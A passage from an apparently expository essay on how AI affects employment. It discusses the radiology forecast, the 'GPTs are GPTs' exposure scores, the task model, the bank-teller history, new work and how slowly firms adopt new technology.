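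Hinton's advice about the labour market would follow from his prediction about machines only if reading scans made up most of a radiologist's job, regulators and insurers accepted a machine's reading on its own, and the number of scans did not grow too much.

Radiologists do much more than look at images. Accounts by Chicago Booth Review, by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, and in a CNN report reprinted as GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) together give this list:

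- finding abnormalities in scans and checking them against the patient's history
- deciding how urgent a case is
- writing and signing the report
- explaining the results and advising other doctors
- examining and monitoring patients
- carrying out procedures, in the case of interventional radiologists

AI now helps with several of these. Of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that US regulators had approved by early 2026, 1,041 were for radiology, according to GRASP Lab. Radiologists use AI to pick out urgent scans, sharpen images, measure organs and draft parts of reports. Rad AI, for instance, sells software that writes the conclusions section of a report. One of the company's founders told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the software saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift.

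Over the same ten years, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. A recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology positions in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to the writer Deena Mousa, quoted in the Australian magazine Inside Story. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in the field to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

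The technologists who operate the scanners are also in short supply. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600. Hinton was talking about radiologists, but the shortage of technologists suggests that demand for imaging as a whole is high.

Hinton's advice was clearly bad. A doctor who ignored it and began a five- or six-year radiology residency in 2016 would have finished around 2021 or 2022 and had little trouble finding work. But some people seem to have listened. A young doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few who chose other careers because of such predictions. If there were many of them, the prediction contributed to today's shortage, though the record number of training places suggests the effect was small.

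The reasons radiologists' employment grew are less clear. Herpfer's explanation is that when AI speeds up reading and report-writing, radiologists spend more time on their other tasks. Demand also rose, with caseloads up 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of that increase to AI tools that made imaging cheaper and faster. But the population was also ageing, and more Americans had health insurance, so the number of scans would probably have risen without AI. Payment rules protect the job as well, since the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Because all these factors were present at once, radiology can't show that AI creates jobs, only that employment and pay can rise in an occupation that uses a lot of AI.

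Economists often say, as Chicago Booth Review does, that Hinton was right about the technology but wrong about the job. The economist Gans gives the technology less credit in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*. He writes that AI has done well where there was plenty of clean data and a clear thing to detect, but that such cases are a minority. In many others, there are too few well-classified images to train on, and someone still has to know what to ask the AI to look for.

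If Gans is right, radiology is weaker evidence for the economists' side than it appears. Hinton's condition was that machines would read scans better than radiologists, and within his ten years they did not do so across the full range of scans. Nobody has yet seen what happens to radiologists' employment when machines meet that condition. They may be getting closer. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, writes that some systems can now produce preliminary interpretations and suggest diagnoses.

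Better AI may also change which part of reading scans people do. Smithsonian Magazine describes radiologists checking a stream of AI decisions, nearly all correct, for the rare mistake. This still takes expertise because, as Wu argues, you can't safely hand over a task unless you understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong, but it might need fewer people per scan.

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He now expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar distinction in 2026, when he said that people who predicted the end of radiology had confused reading scans with the whole job.

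### How "GPTs are GPTs" scores tasks

Researchers needed new scores after ChatGPT appeared, because Frey and Osborne's were for a different kind of technology. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published the most influential ones in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The title is a pun, since economists also use "GPT" for a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine.

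Their unit was the task, as in the earlier "suitability for machine learning" scores on which they built. For more than 19,000 tasks in O\*NET, they asked whether a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. Each task went into one of three groups:

- E0, not exposed: the model saves too little time or makes the result worse.
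- E1, directly exposed: a chatbot alone can halve the time.
- E2, exposed with added software: a chatbot alone can't halve the time, but a tool that someone could build on top of it would.

The authors rated the tasks along with a group of contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the same tasks separately.

An occupation's exposure depends heavily on how much weight E2 tasks get. Suppose a job has 20 equally important tasks, of which four are E1, eight are E2 and eight are E0. The table gives this job's score under each of the three weightings that Eloundou and colleagues used. It also gives the share of American workers whose jobs had about half or more of their tasks exposed under each weighting, according to the human ratings.

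| What counts as exposed | Score of the example job | US workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| E1 only | 20% | 3% |
| E1, plus half of E2 | 40% | 19% |
| E1 and all of E2 | 60% | 49% |

The commonly quoted 19% comes from the middle row, as does the study's other well-known figure, that about 80% of workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed. The half weight is a rough allowance for the effort of building the extra software. The range is just as wide in *GPTs are GPTs*, the version published in *Science*. About 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces, and just over 46% do once current and likely future software is included.

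Neither of the well-known figures measures job losses. If all tasks take equally long and a chatbot can halve the time needed for half of them, it saves a quarter of the working week. If it can do so for a tenth of them, it saves 5%, or two hours in a 40-hour week. The 80% figure therefore mostly shows how widely small effects could spread.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their scores. They did not predict when firms would adopt the technology, or try to separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one. Their raters knew a lot about language models but little about most of the occupations, and some results looked odd, such as a fairly high score for barbers. The most basic problem is that a job may not be a list of tasks at all. They wrote that if skill at work consists partly of things that no list mentions, their analysis "would largely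 be invalidated".

The human raters and GPT-4 also agreed only slightly more often than chance on which tasks a chatbot alone could speed up. They gave the same answer about 81% of the time, but each put only about one task in seven in that group, and two raters who chose that many tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.59 when E2 tasks counted for half.

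The pattern across occupations was almost the reverse of what Frey and Osborne had found in 2013, when low-paid and less-educated workers appeared to be most at risk. In 2023, exposure tended to rise with pay, and the new scores were negatively correlated with the old ones once the other measures were taken into account. Frey and Osborne had contrasted a dishwasher, whose job seemed easy to automate because it needs little social skill, with a public relations specialist. Eloundou and colleagues gave public relations specialists a score of about 81%, one of the highest of any occupation, and the group that includes dishwashers an average of 6%.

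Part of this reversal arises because the 2013 probabilities covered robots and the 2023 scores did not. That can't explain the change for public relations specialists, or for writers, who also scored above 80%. Frey and Osborne had thought that highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated in the following decades. A high exposure score doesn't mean that a job will be automated, so the 2023 scores don't prove them wrong, but language models have clearly weakened one of their three bottlenecks to automation. Frey and Osborne had consulted machine-learning researchers at a leading university and still had trouble predicting which tasks machines would learn next.

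### Whether exposure scores predict job losses

A useful exposure score should predict which occupations AI will affect. Researchers can now test such scores by comparing more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The results depend partly on who does the scoring. Many researchers now have language models rate the tasks, as Eloundou and colleagues did. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2026), Henseke, Davies and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. They combined the ratings with surveys in which British workers said how important each task was in their jobs. The share of British jobs that scored above one half was less than 0.1% with one model as the rater and 38% with another.

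The models' rankings of jobs agreed much better, with a correlation between 0.74 and 0.92 for any two models. Switching to another version from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching companies, so a score can become outdated when the model that produced it does. Exposure scores are reasonably good for judging whether one job is more exposed than another, but poor for estimating the percentage of jobs exposed, which is the figure that gets into headlines.

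Henseke and colleagues then used the rankings to look at pay and job adverts. After 2022, pay in an occupation a quarter of the way from the top of the exposure ranking fell by about 2% relative to pay in one a quarter of the way from the bottom. They found a fall with each of the nine raters' rankings. However, the decline had begun before ChatGPT existed, so it may have had nothing to do with AI.

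The job adverts were even less conclusive. Adverts for exposed occupations fell after 2022 whichever rater's scores were used, as someone worried about AI would expect. But exposed jobs are largely office jobs that people can do from home, and demand for those may have changed after the pandemic for reasons other than AI. When the researchers allowed for this, seven of the nine raters' scores gave a significant increase in adverts for exposed jobs and two gave a small decrease, so a study that used only one rater could have reported either result. The combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

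A study by Lambert and Schindler, which Henseke and colleagues discuss, raises the same problem. In its data, the scope for remote work, rather than exposure to language models, explains the decline in early-career hiring. This affects any study that attributes falling employment in exposed occupations to AI without separating the effect of remote work from that of AI exposure.

The scores are still useful. Henseke and colleagues found that their index helped predict which workers reported using AI, beyond what other measures could already predict. AI use is closer to what an exposure score should measure, and researchers can also check the scores against records of actual use, such as the data Anthropic publishes about its own models. It is harder to infer effects on employment from use. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared exposure measures from many studies and found that most now give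 high-wage jobs higher scores, but that it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for a worker. A worker with a score of 80% could soon become far more productive with AI or be replaced by it.

If some exposed occupations gain workers while others lose them, the average effect can be zero even though AI is changing employment a great deal. A weak relationship between exposure and job losses is therefore evidence against the forecast that exposed jobs will disappear, but not against large effects in particular occupations.

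### When AI handles whole projects

Technologists can reasonably reply to much of this that the gap between exposed tasks and lost jobs depends on what AI systems could do when researchers measured it. Frey and Osborne's critics argued that bookkeepers were less at risk because machines could not do parts of the job, but AI may become able to do more of those parts.

Tasks in most jobs form sequences, which Lee (2026) calls workflows in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*. Developers increasingly build agents, AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal, and researchers have begun to test them on whole workflows. The Remote Labor Index, for example, gives agents entire freelance projects. An exposure score that rates tasks one at a time doesn't measure an agent's ability to join them together.

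That ability could arrive rather suddenly. Suppose an AI must get all ten steps of a project right, and errors in different steps are independent. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the project without help about 60% of the time (0.95^10). At 99% per step, it does so about 90% of the time. A small improvement on single tasks, which might not change an exposure score, could turn a system that needs constant supervision into one that usually works without help.

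Some of the remaining human tasks may also exist only because people do the rest of the work. Group work, which Arntz and colleagues treated as a sign that a job was hard to automate, is one possible example. People often meet to divide up a project and then combine the parts, and a project done entirely by AI needs fewer such meetings. Some early evidence comes from software development, where del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that developers who used AI spent less time on coordination and project management and more on technical work.

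Some economists who use the radiology example accept the condition this reply depends on. Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a job won't go away "until AI is fully able to do the entirety of all the tasks". He thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run unless AI leaps to artificial general intelligence. Someone who expects that leap within a few years could accept his account of radiology and still forecast large job losses.

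A job still involves more than finishing projects. Somebody has to decide which project is worth doing, describe it well enough for the AI, and take responsibility if it goes wrong. Lee expects firms that use agents to need fewer people in some support roles but more for oversight, integration and checking. How many more is an open question. If one person can check the work of ten agents, there may be far fewer jobs even though none of the checking has been automated.

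The gap should also close at different speeds in different occupations. Even if an AI could do everything a radiologist does, Medicare pays only for a physician's reading, and it is still unclear who would be liable for a missed diagnosis. Those obstacles do not depend on what the AI can do, although a long record of better results would give insurers and patients a reason to want them removed. No such rule stops a company from using an AI to keep its books. If whole-project AI does start to eliminate jobs, the first losses will probably be in unlicensed office work, where few human tasks remain and employers can make the change without needing permission.

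## What automation does to the demand for workers

A company that uses AI to keep its books needs fewer hours of human bookkeeping for the same accounts. The country could still need as many workers, and even as many bookkeepers, because cheaper bookkeeping changes what people buy and which jobs exist. Labour economists usually analyse these changes with the task model, which they have developed since the early 2000s.

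### The task model

In older economic models, technology makes people more productive at the work they already do, and machines replace workers only gradually. In 2003, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane instead treated each job as a set of tasks. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, such as reconciling bank statements, and to help them with problem-solving. Jobs made up mostly of routine tasks have since become less common in most rich countries.

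If a machine can completely replace people in one task, jobs can disappear quickly. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940. In the cities that adopted it, the number of local telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% within a decade.

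Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended the model to the whole economy in papers published in 2018 and 2019. In their version, what workers earn in total is:

total pay = output × labour share

Automation lowers the labour share through the displacement effect and raises output through the productivity effect. Demand for labour rises if output grows enough to make up for the smaller share, and falls if it doesn't.

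Suppose output is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so workers earn 60. If automation cuts the labour share to 54%, workers' total pay rises only if output grows to more than about 111. Total pay would fall to 56.7 at an output of 105 and rise to 64.8 at an output of 120. A rise in total pay can mean higher wages, more jobs or both, depending on how many more people are able and willing to do the work.

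New tasks counteract displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect. In their model, new tasks in which people have an advantage always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour.

A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, including $60 in wages, and a machine can do work that accounts for $20 of those wages. If the machine costs $19 per unit, the firm will use it. Wages per unit fall by a third, but the price falls by only 1%. Sales would have to rise by half to keep everyone employed, which would require a price elasticity of about 40. If the machine costs $2 per unit, the price can fall by 18%, and an elasticity of about 2 is enough. Customers also save $18 per unit, instead of $1, which they can spend on other things. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term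 "so-so" technologies for machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace.

Technologists who warn about job losses usually have very capable AI in mind. Such AI is more threatening because it could take over many more tasks. For a given set of tasks, though, cheaper and better AI has a larger productivity effect.

### How much more customers buy

For a single product, the size of the productivity effect depends mostly on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose 100 people make a product, automation halves the labour needed for each unit, and the price halves too. With elasticity ε, sales multiply by 2^ε, and since each unit needs half the labour, employment is:

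100 × ½ × 2^ε = 100 × 2^(ε−1)

| Price elasticity | Sales, compared with before | People employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 71 |
| 1 | 200% | 100 |
| 2 | 400% | 200 |

Employment therefore grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. This rule rests on the same assumptions as the earlier example of 1,000 workers, including a constant elasticity and firms that pass on the whole saving. It also depends on product quality, hours per worker and customers' incomes staying the same.

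The result depends heavily on some of these assumptions. If firms face little competition and pass on only half the saving, the price falls by 25% instead of 50%. Employment then drops to about 89, even with an elasticity of 2.

Elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant over a long period, since people who can barely afford shirts will buy many more when the price falls, but people with full wardrobes won't. If automation halves both the price of a shirt and the labour needed to make it five times in a row, the elasticity might be 2 for the first halving, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the remaining three. Employment would then go from 100 to 200, stay at 200, and fall to 141, 100 and 71. The technology improves at the same rate throughout, yet someone who saw only the first two rounds would conclude that automation never reduces employment in this industry.

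Weaving is a historical example of demand growing enough to offset automation. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that power looms eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers grew, so factories must have produced more than 50 times as much cloth. Population and incomes were also growing, so lower prices probably explain only part of the increase.

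The gains did not necessarily go to the people whose work the looms replaced. Bessen counts factory weavers, but Tawil notes that hand-weavers' wages and employment fell sharply once the mechanised loom had spread, and that many thousands of artisans lost their work. According to Bessen, factory workers' wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution, until employers had standardised skills and training.

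In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, farm productivity rose so much faster than demand for food that farm employment collapsed. Forecasters disagree about whether the work AI can do is more like weaving or farming. Autor thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code "appears almost limitless". Tawil, who quotes this, is less sure about law, and doubts that firms would become twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much. If AI also halved the labour needed for each case, the number of cases would have to double to keep the same number of lawyers employed.

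### Bank tellers and cash machines

The cash machine is economists' favourite example of automation that didn't destroy jobs. American banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and expanded their use rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over two of a teller's most common tasks, dispensing cash and taking deposits. Bessen, who worked at Boston University's law school, found that the number of tellers did not fall as the machines spread.

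One reason he gives is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, because the average urban branch needed only 13 tellers in 2004, down from 20 in 1988. Banks then opened more branches to compete for customers, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. The other reason is that tellers' remaining work became more valuable, because banks wanted people who could get to know customers, especially small businesses, and sell them other services.

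By Bessen's numbers, the extra branches don't quite make up for the smaller staffs. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 tellers, while 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, or about 7% fewer. The number of urban branches would have had to grow by 54% to keep every job. Since the national total held up, banks must have added tellers elsewhere or at other times.

It is also hard to know how many of the new branches the cash machine caused. The United States was loosening its legal limits on branch banking in the same period, and a 1994 law let banks open branches across state lines, so some of the expansion would probably have happened anyway.

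The bank teller story has become more optimistic as it has been retold. An August 2026 Fortune article describes teller employment as "broadly stable" from 1980 to 2010. In Bank of America's 2026 version, covered in another Fortune article (2026), the number of tellers rose. Even if the number was stable, tellers became a smaller share of US workers, because total US employment grew by about 40% over those thirty years.

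Popular versions also tend to leave out the later decline in bank branches and teller jobs. The number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010, then fell by roughly 20,000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond (2025). Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, and job adverts for tellers by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and expects that number to fall another 13% by 2035.

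The choice of dates can hide this decline. An article from Brookings, a think tank, reassures readers that there were slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, but that comparison leaves out the peak in 2010.

The essayist David Oks attributes the later fall in bank teller jobs to "paradigm replacement" rather than the automation of tasks. The cash machine took over some of a branch's work, which made branches cheaper to run and worth building. Phones then let customers deposit cheques and send money without visiting a branch. Once customers stopped coming, lower running costs no longer gave banks a reason to open new branches.

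A technologist who predicted in the 1970s that machines would replace tellers was therefore wrong for more than thirty years. The prediction then came partly true, but because of a different machine. The delay mattered a lot to tellers, since one who was mid-career in the 1980s could usually expect to retire before the decline. But economists who use tellers as evidence that automation preserves jobs need to explain why they leave out the years after 2010.

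### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Economists often accuse people who predict mass unemployment of the "lump of labour" fallacy. The British economist David Schloss coined the term in 1891 for the belief that "a fixed amount of work exists", so that when one worker or machine does more, less remains for everyone else. The amount of work isn't fixed, because when productivity rises, somebody receives the gain as higher pay, higher profits or lower prices, and can spend it on things that other people make.

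Anyone who predicts permanent unemployment because tasks are automated, without considering where the savings go, can fairly be accused of the lump-of-labour fallacy. Wiener made this mistake in his 1949 letter. The accusation also fairly applies to the idea that working more slowly or retiring early must leave more jobs for others.

This criticism is unfair when applied to a forecast about one occupation, because demand for a single product can be close to fixed, as it was for groceries in the checkout kiosk example. The savings may create jobs in restaurants or hospitals, but that doesn't make the forecast for cashiers wrong.

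The charge of assuming a fixed amount of work is also unfair to someone who argues that machines will do the additional work too. In Leontief's example of horses, people moved far more goods than before, but engines did the extra hauling more cheaply. A person who fears the same for human workers may still be wrong about what AI can do.

Autor and three fellow economists acknowledge that their profession has systematically dismissed public fears about technology, and they call the standard argument "not as ironclad as it may appear". They explain that demand for labour keeps pace with productivity only if the labour share stays constant. That share was fairly stable for much of the twentieth century, but it has fallen in many rich countries since the early 2000s. In the United States it has dropped by about six percentage points, or a tenth of its earlier level.

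The labour share has risen in some decades and fallen in others, and the variety of jobs has grown. A task model in which automation is the only force fits neither fact, because it implies that the labour share would mostly have declined and that people would have crowded into fewer and fewer kinds of work as machines took over the rest. Acemoglu and Restrepo's new tasks could explain both facts, and economists have tried to measure these tasks.

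### How much work is new

The most widely quoted result, from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), is that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The researchers used the US Census Bureau's index of tens of thousands of job titles, which helps its staff classify what people write on census forms. The bureau adds a title when enough people report a job that doesn't fit any existing one. Additions include airplane designer in 1950, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and wind turbine technician in 2010.

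The index doesn't record how many people hold each title, so the researchers had to estimate this. If an occupation had 200 titles and 10 were new, they assumed that 5% of its workers were doing new work. The estimated share of workers doing new work ranged from 46% in production jobs to 74% among professionals.

A new job title doesn't always describe a new kind of work. The bureau added tattooers in 1950 and sommeliers in 2010, but people had done both jobs long before. Titles enter the index when a speciality becomes common enough, or when people need new expertise for an old activity, as electricians do for solar panels. Tawil's paraphrase, that 60% of jobs were in "professions that did not exist" in 1940, is therefore too strong.

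The 60% is probably too high as well. For their 2026 paper, the same four researchers matched the titles directly to people's own descriptions of their jobs, using confidential survey records. They found that 18.3% of American workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, whereas the earlier method would have given about one in three. The 18.3% may be somewhat low, because the researchers treated doubtful matches as old work. It also covers a shorter period, so it can't simply replace the 60%.

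Even the lower number represents many jobs. By the same direct method, 7.2% of workers in 1950 had jobs introduced since 1930. At that pace, 18% of workers would have new jobs after five decades, almost exactly the share the researchers found for recent years. They warn against concluding that new work appears as fast as it used to, since people do not move into new jobs at a steady rate.

It is less clear that automation creates this work. In the 2024 study, the researchers compared the text of US patents issued since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail-processing equipment matched the work of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation, meaning technology that makes an occupation's output better or more varied, if it resembled what the occupation produced.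 A 1999 patent on strengthening fingernails matched the occupation that includes nail technicians.

Occupations with more augmentation patents gained new job titles and grew. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and employment fell in the occupations they affected. To test whether the patents caused these changes, the researchers looked only at patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and found the same pattern. They also found signs that automation had reduced employment more strongly since 1980 than before, while augmentation's positive effect on employment had not grown. They caution that their measures are too rough to settle this.

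History therefore gives less support than people often think to the claim that automation itself creates replacement jobs. New work came from other inventions and from growing demand, such as an ageing population's need for more kinds of care. The same technology can both automate and augment work, and occupations with a lot of automation also tended to have a lot of augmentation. But the balance between them can change, and forecasts based on how many tasks AI can take over don't measure augmentation.

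New work also tends to go to people other than those who lost the old work. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, for people without a degree, in low-paid services. Workers under 30 are the most likely to have a new kind of job, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely.

From 2011 to 2023, people in new jobs earned about 1.8% more than similar people in older jobs in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium was about 3.8% for new jobs linked to technology and 1% for the rest. It was also higher for more recent job titles, probably because few people have the necessary skills at first. Public policy can affect where new work appears. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that counties where the US government built large factories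 during the Second World War had a slightly higher share of new work in 1950, but not in 1940.

### When wages and employment move in opposite directions

Automation can increase the number of people in an occupation while lowering their pay, or reduce the number while raising pay. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the outcome depends on which tasks automation removes.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. For accounting clerks, computers mostly removed the simpler part, such as basic bookkeeping, and left problems that take training to solve. For inventory clerks, computers removed much of the skilled part, such as working out prices, and left counting, weighing and stocking shelves. The two occupations then went in opposite directions, as these figures show, with pay adjusted for inflation:

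| Occupation | Employed in 1980 | Employed in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson assume that people with more expertise can do the work of people with less, but not the other way round. They also assume that each worker in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, because splitting them up would be impractical. If a machine takes over the hardest task, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, everyone in the job must be able to do the harder tasks that remain, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

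Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, who needed a detailed knowledge of local streets until satellite navigation made it unnecessary. Thompson said the result was "lower wages, but many more drivers".

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson used the words in task descriptions to measure how much expertise thousands of tasks required. They counted a word as a sign of expertise if it was rare in ordinary writing and appeared mainly in one field, such as engineering or plumbing. They then compared official job descriptions from 1977 with recent ones to see which tasks 303 occupations had lost and gained. In occupations that lost relatively simple tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall compared with other occupations, while the opposite happened in those that lost relatively expert tasks.

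Occupations that lost tasks overall shrank and those that gained tasks grew, whatever happened to the level of expertise they required. Autor's MIT teaching slides (2026) illustrate how the effect also depends on which tasks are lost, with an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. If the lost tasks are the expert ones, employment rises while wages stay flat or fall. If they are the inexpert ones, wages rise while employment stays flat or falls. A standard exposure score would be 25% in both cases.

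Other explanations could account for some of the pattern. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because businesses didn't want much more bookkeeping when it got cheaper. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this is plausible, but they rule it out in their model by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1. Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise if the lowest-paid clerks leave. The growth of online shopping probably created work for inventory clerks that had little to do with how hard the job was.

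If the theory is roughly right, forecasts that count only jobs could miss much of the harm. If AI lets beginners do work that used to take ten years of training, employment in that occupation might rise while pay falls for everyone already in it. Technologists looking for mass layoffs would not find them, and economists citing steady employment would overlook the fall in pay.

### No law guarantees new jobs

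The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a technologist, has written that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will", a stronger version of the economists' historical argument than most labour economists would accept. In the task model, the productivity effect and new tasks need not be as large as the displacement effect. They often have been, but that reflects past inventions and past demand and may not hold in future.

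In the United States, the forces that offset displacement have recently been too small to make up for it. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate how each force had changed the demand for labour. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced demand by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by about 0.47%, almost cancelling the loss. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to about 0.7% a year and the effect of new tasks fell to about 0.35%. Productivity also grew more slowly, which weakened the other offsetting force. These estimates are indirect, because the researchers inferred new tasks from changes in the labour share within industries rather than observing them. But the pattern fits the patent study's evidence that automation has become more damaging to employment since 1980.

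Industrial robots offer a more direct test. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Some industries, above all car manufacturing, adopted many robots and others almost none, so an area's exposure depended on its initial mix of industries. Employment and wages fell in the more exposed areas relative to the less exposed ones. The more exposed areas had not been doing worse before 1990, which makes it more likely that robots were responsible.

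Even after trying to account for the benefits of cheaper goods to other areas, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In a population of 100,000 with 60,000 employed, that means 60 more robots and 200 fewer jobs. The national loss is small because there were few robots, but it contradicts the claim that technology never reduces employment. The fall in wages also suggests that displaced workers did not simply find equally good jobs nearby.

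Studies of individual firms can give the opposite impression. Tawil cites research on Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and increased their employment by 23%. They used the machines to make new products, such as specialised pistons, rather than to replace workers. The result may reflect a real difference in how firms use technology. But a firm that automates can also grow by taking customers from rivals, and a study of the adopters would leave out the rivals' job losses. Comparisons of whole areas include the losses at local rivals.

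Two centuries of growing employment are still good evidence that economies can create work on a large scale, so anyone forecasting that they will stop needs a reason. AI may be one, because a new task raises demand for workers only if people do it better or more cheaply than machines. Past machines could not learn new tasks as those tasks appeared. If AI can learn them as quickly as people can, inventing more tasks would no longer reliably restore demand for workers, although comparative advantage might still leave people with some work.

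## The speed of adoption and the growth of AI's abilities

Whether people keep an advantage in new tasks depends partly on how fast AI improves, and how soon AI affects their jobs depends on how fast employers adopt it. Technologists tend to overlook the delay in adoption, while economists tend to overlook further improvement in AI.

An invented example shows how the two mistakes play out over time. Suppose AI can now do 20% of the work in an economy, and employers hand over a quarter of that. Both shares then rise for ten years:

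| | Now | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can do | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Part of it that employers hand over | 25% | 40% | 75% |
| Work that AI actually does | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Forecast that ignores improvement in AI | 5% | 8% | 15% |

The top row, which is the forecast that ignores the delay in adoption, is two and a half times too high after three years but only a third too high after ten. The forecast that ignores improvement in AI is two and a half times too low after three years and four times too low after ten. On these numbers, technologists' forecasts are least accurate for the next few years, while economists' are least accurate for the more distant future.

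### Why electric motors took so long

The classic study of slow adoption is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. American companies had been buying computers for decades without much visible effect on national productivity. David pointed out that electrification had also been slow to change factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about twenty more years to reach half.

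In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. The machines had to stand near a shaft, even if that put them in the wrong order for the work. When the engine stopped for repairs, every machine stopped. The first owners to use electricity often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but changed little else.

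The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, switch them off separately and build lighter factories on a single floor. But this meant redesigning the factory, and an owner with a working steam plant had little reason to scrap it early. Productivity growth in manufacturing did not jump until the 1920s. David credited electric motors with roughly half of the jump.

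A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the owner who replaced only the engine. Several economic forecasts of AI therefore assume a long delay. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the assumptions behind twelve forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Economists at Goldman Sachs note that productivity booms have tended to start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the delay for electricity at about 30 years. AI Frontiers gives 40 years for electrification and 20 for computers. These numbers depend on the starting date chosen, but none is close to the one to five years in Amodei's forecast.

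AI could still spread faster than motors did. Most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need to use it, so companies don't need new buildings. AI may also speed up its own adoption, as AI Frontiers notes, by doing some of the compliance work that slows companies down. An agent that completes whole projects might require little reorganisation, because a manager could brief it much like a freelancer. These arguments are weaker where the delay comes from licensing boards, insurers or customers, or from managers who would have to redesign their own departments.

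### AI use in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used it to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. The new wording caused that rise, so it doesn't show that use nearly doubled.

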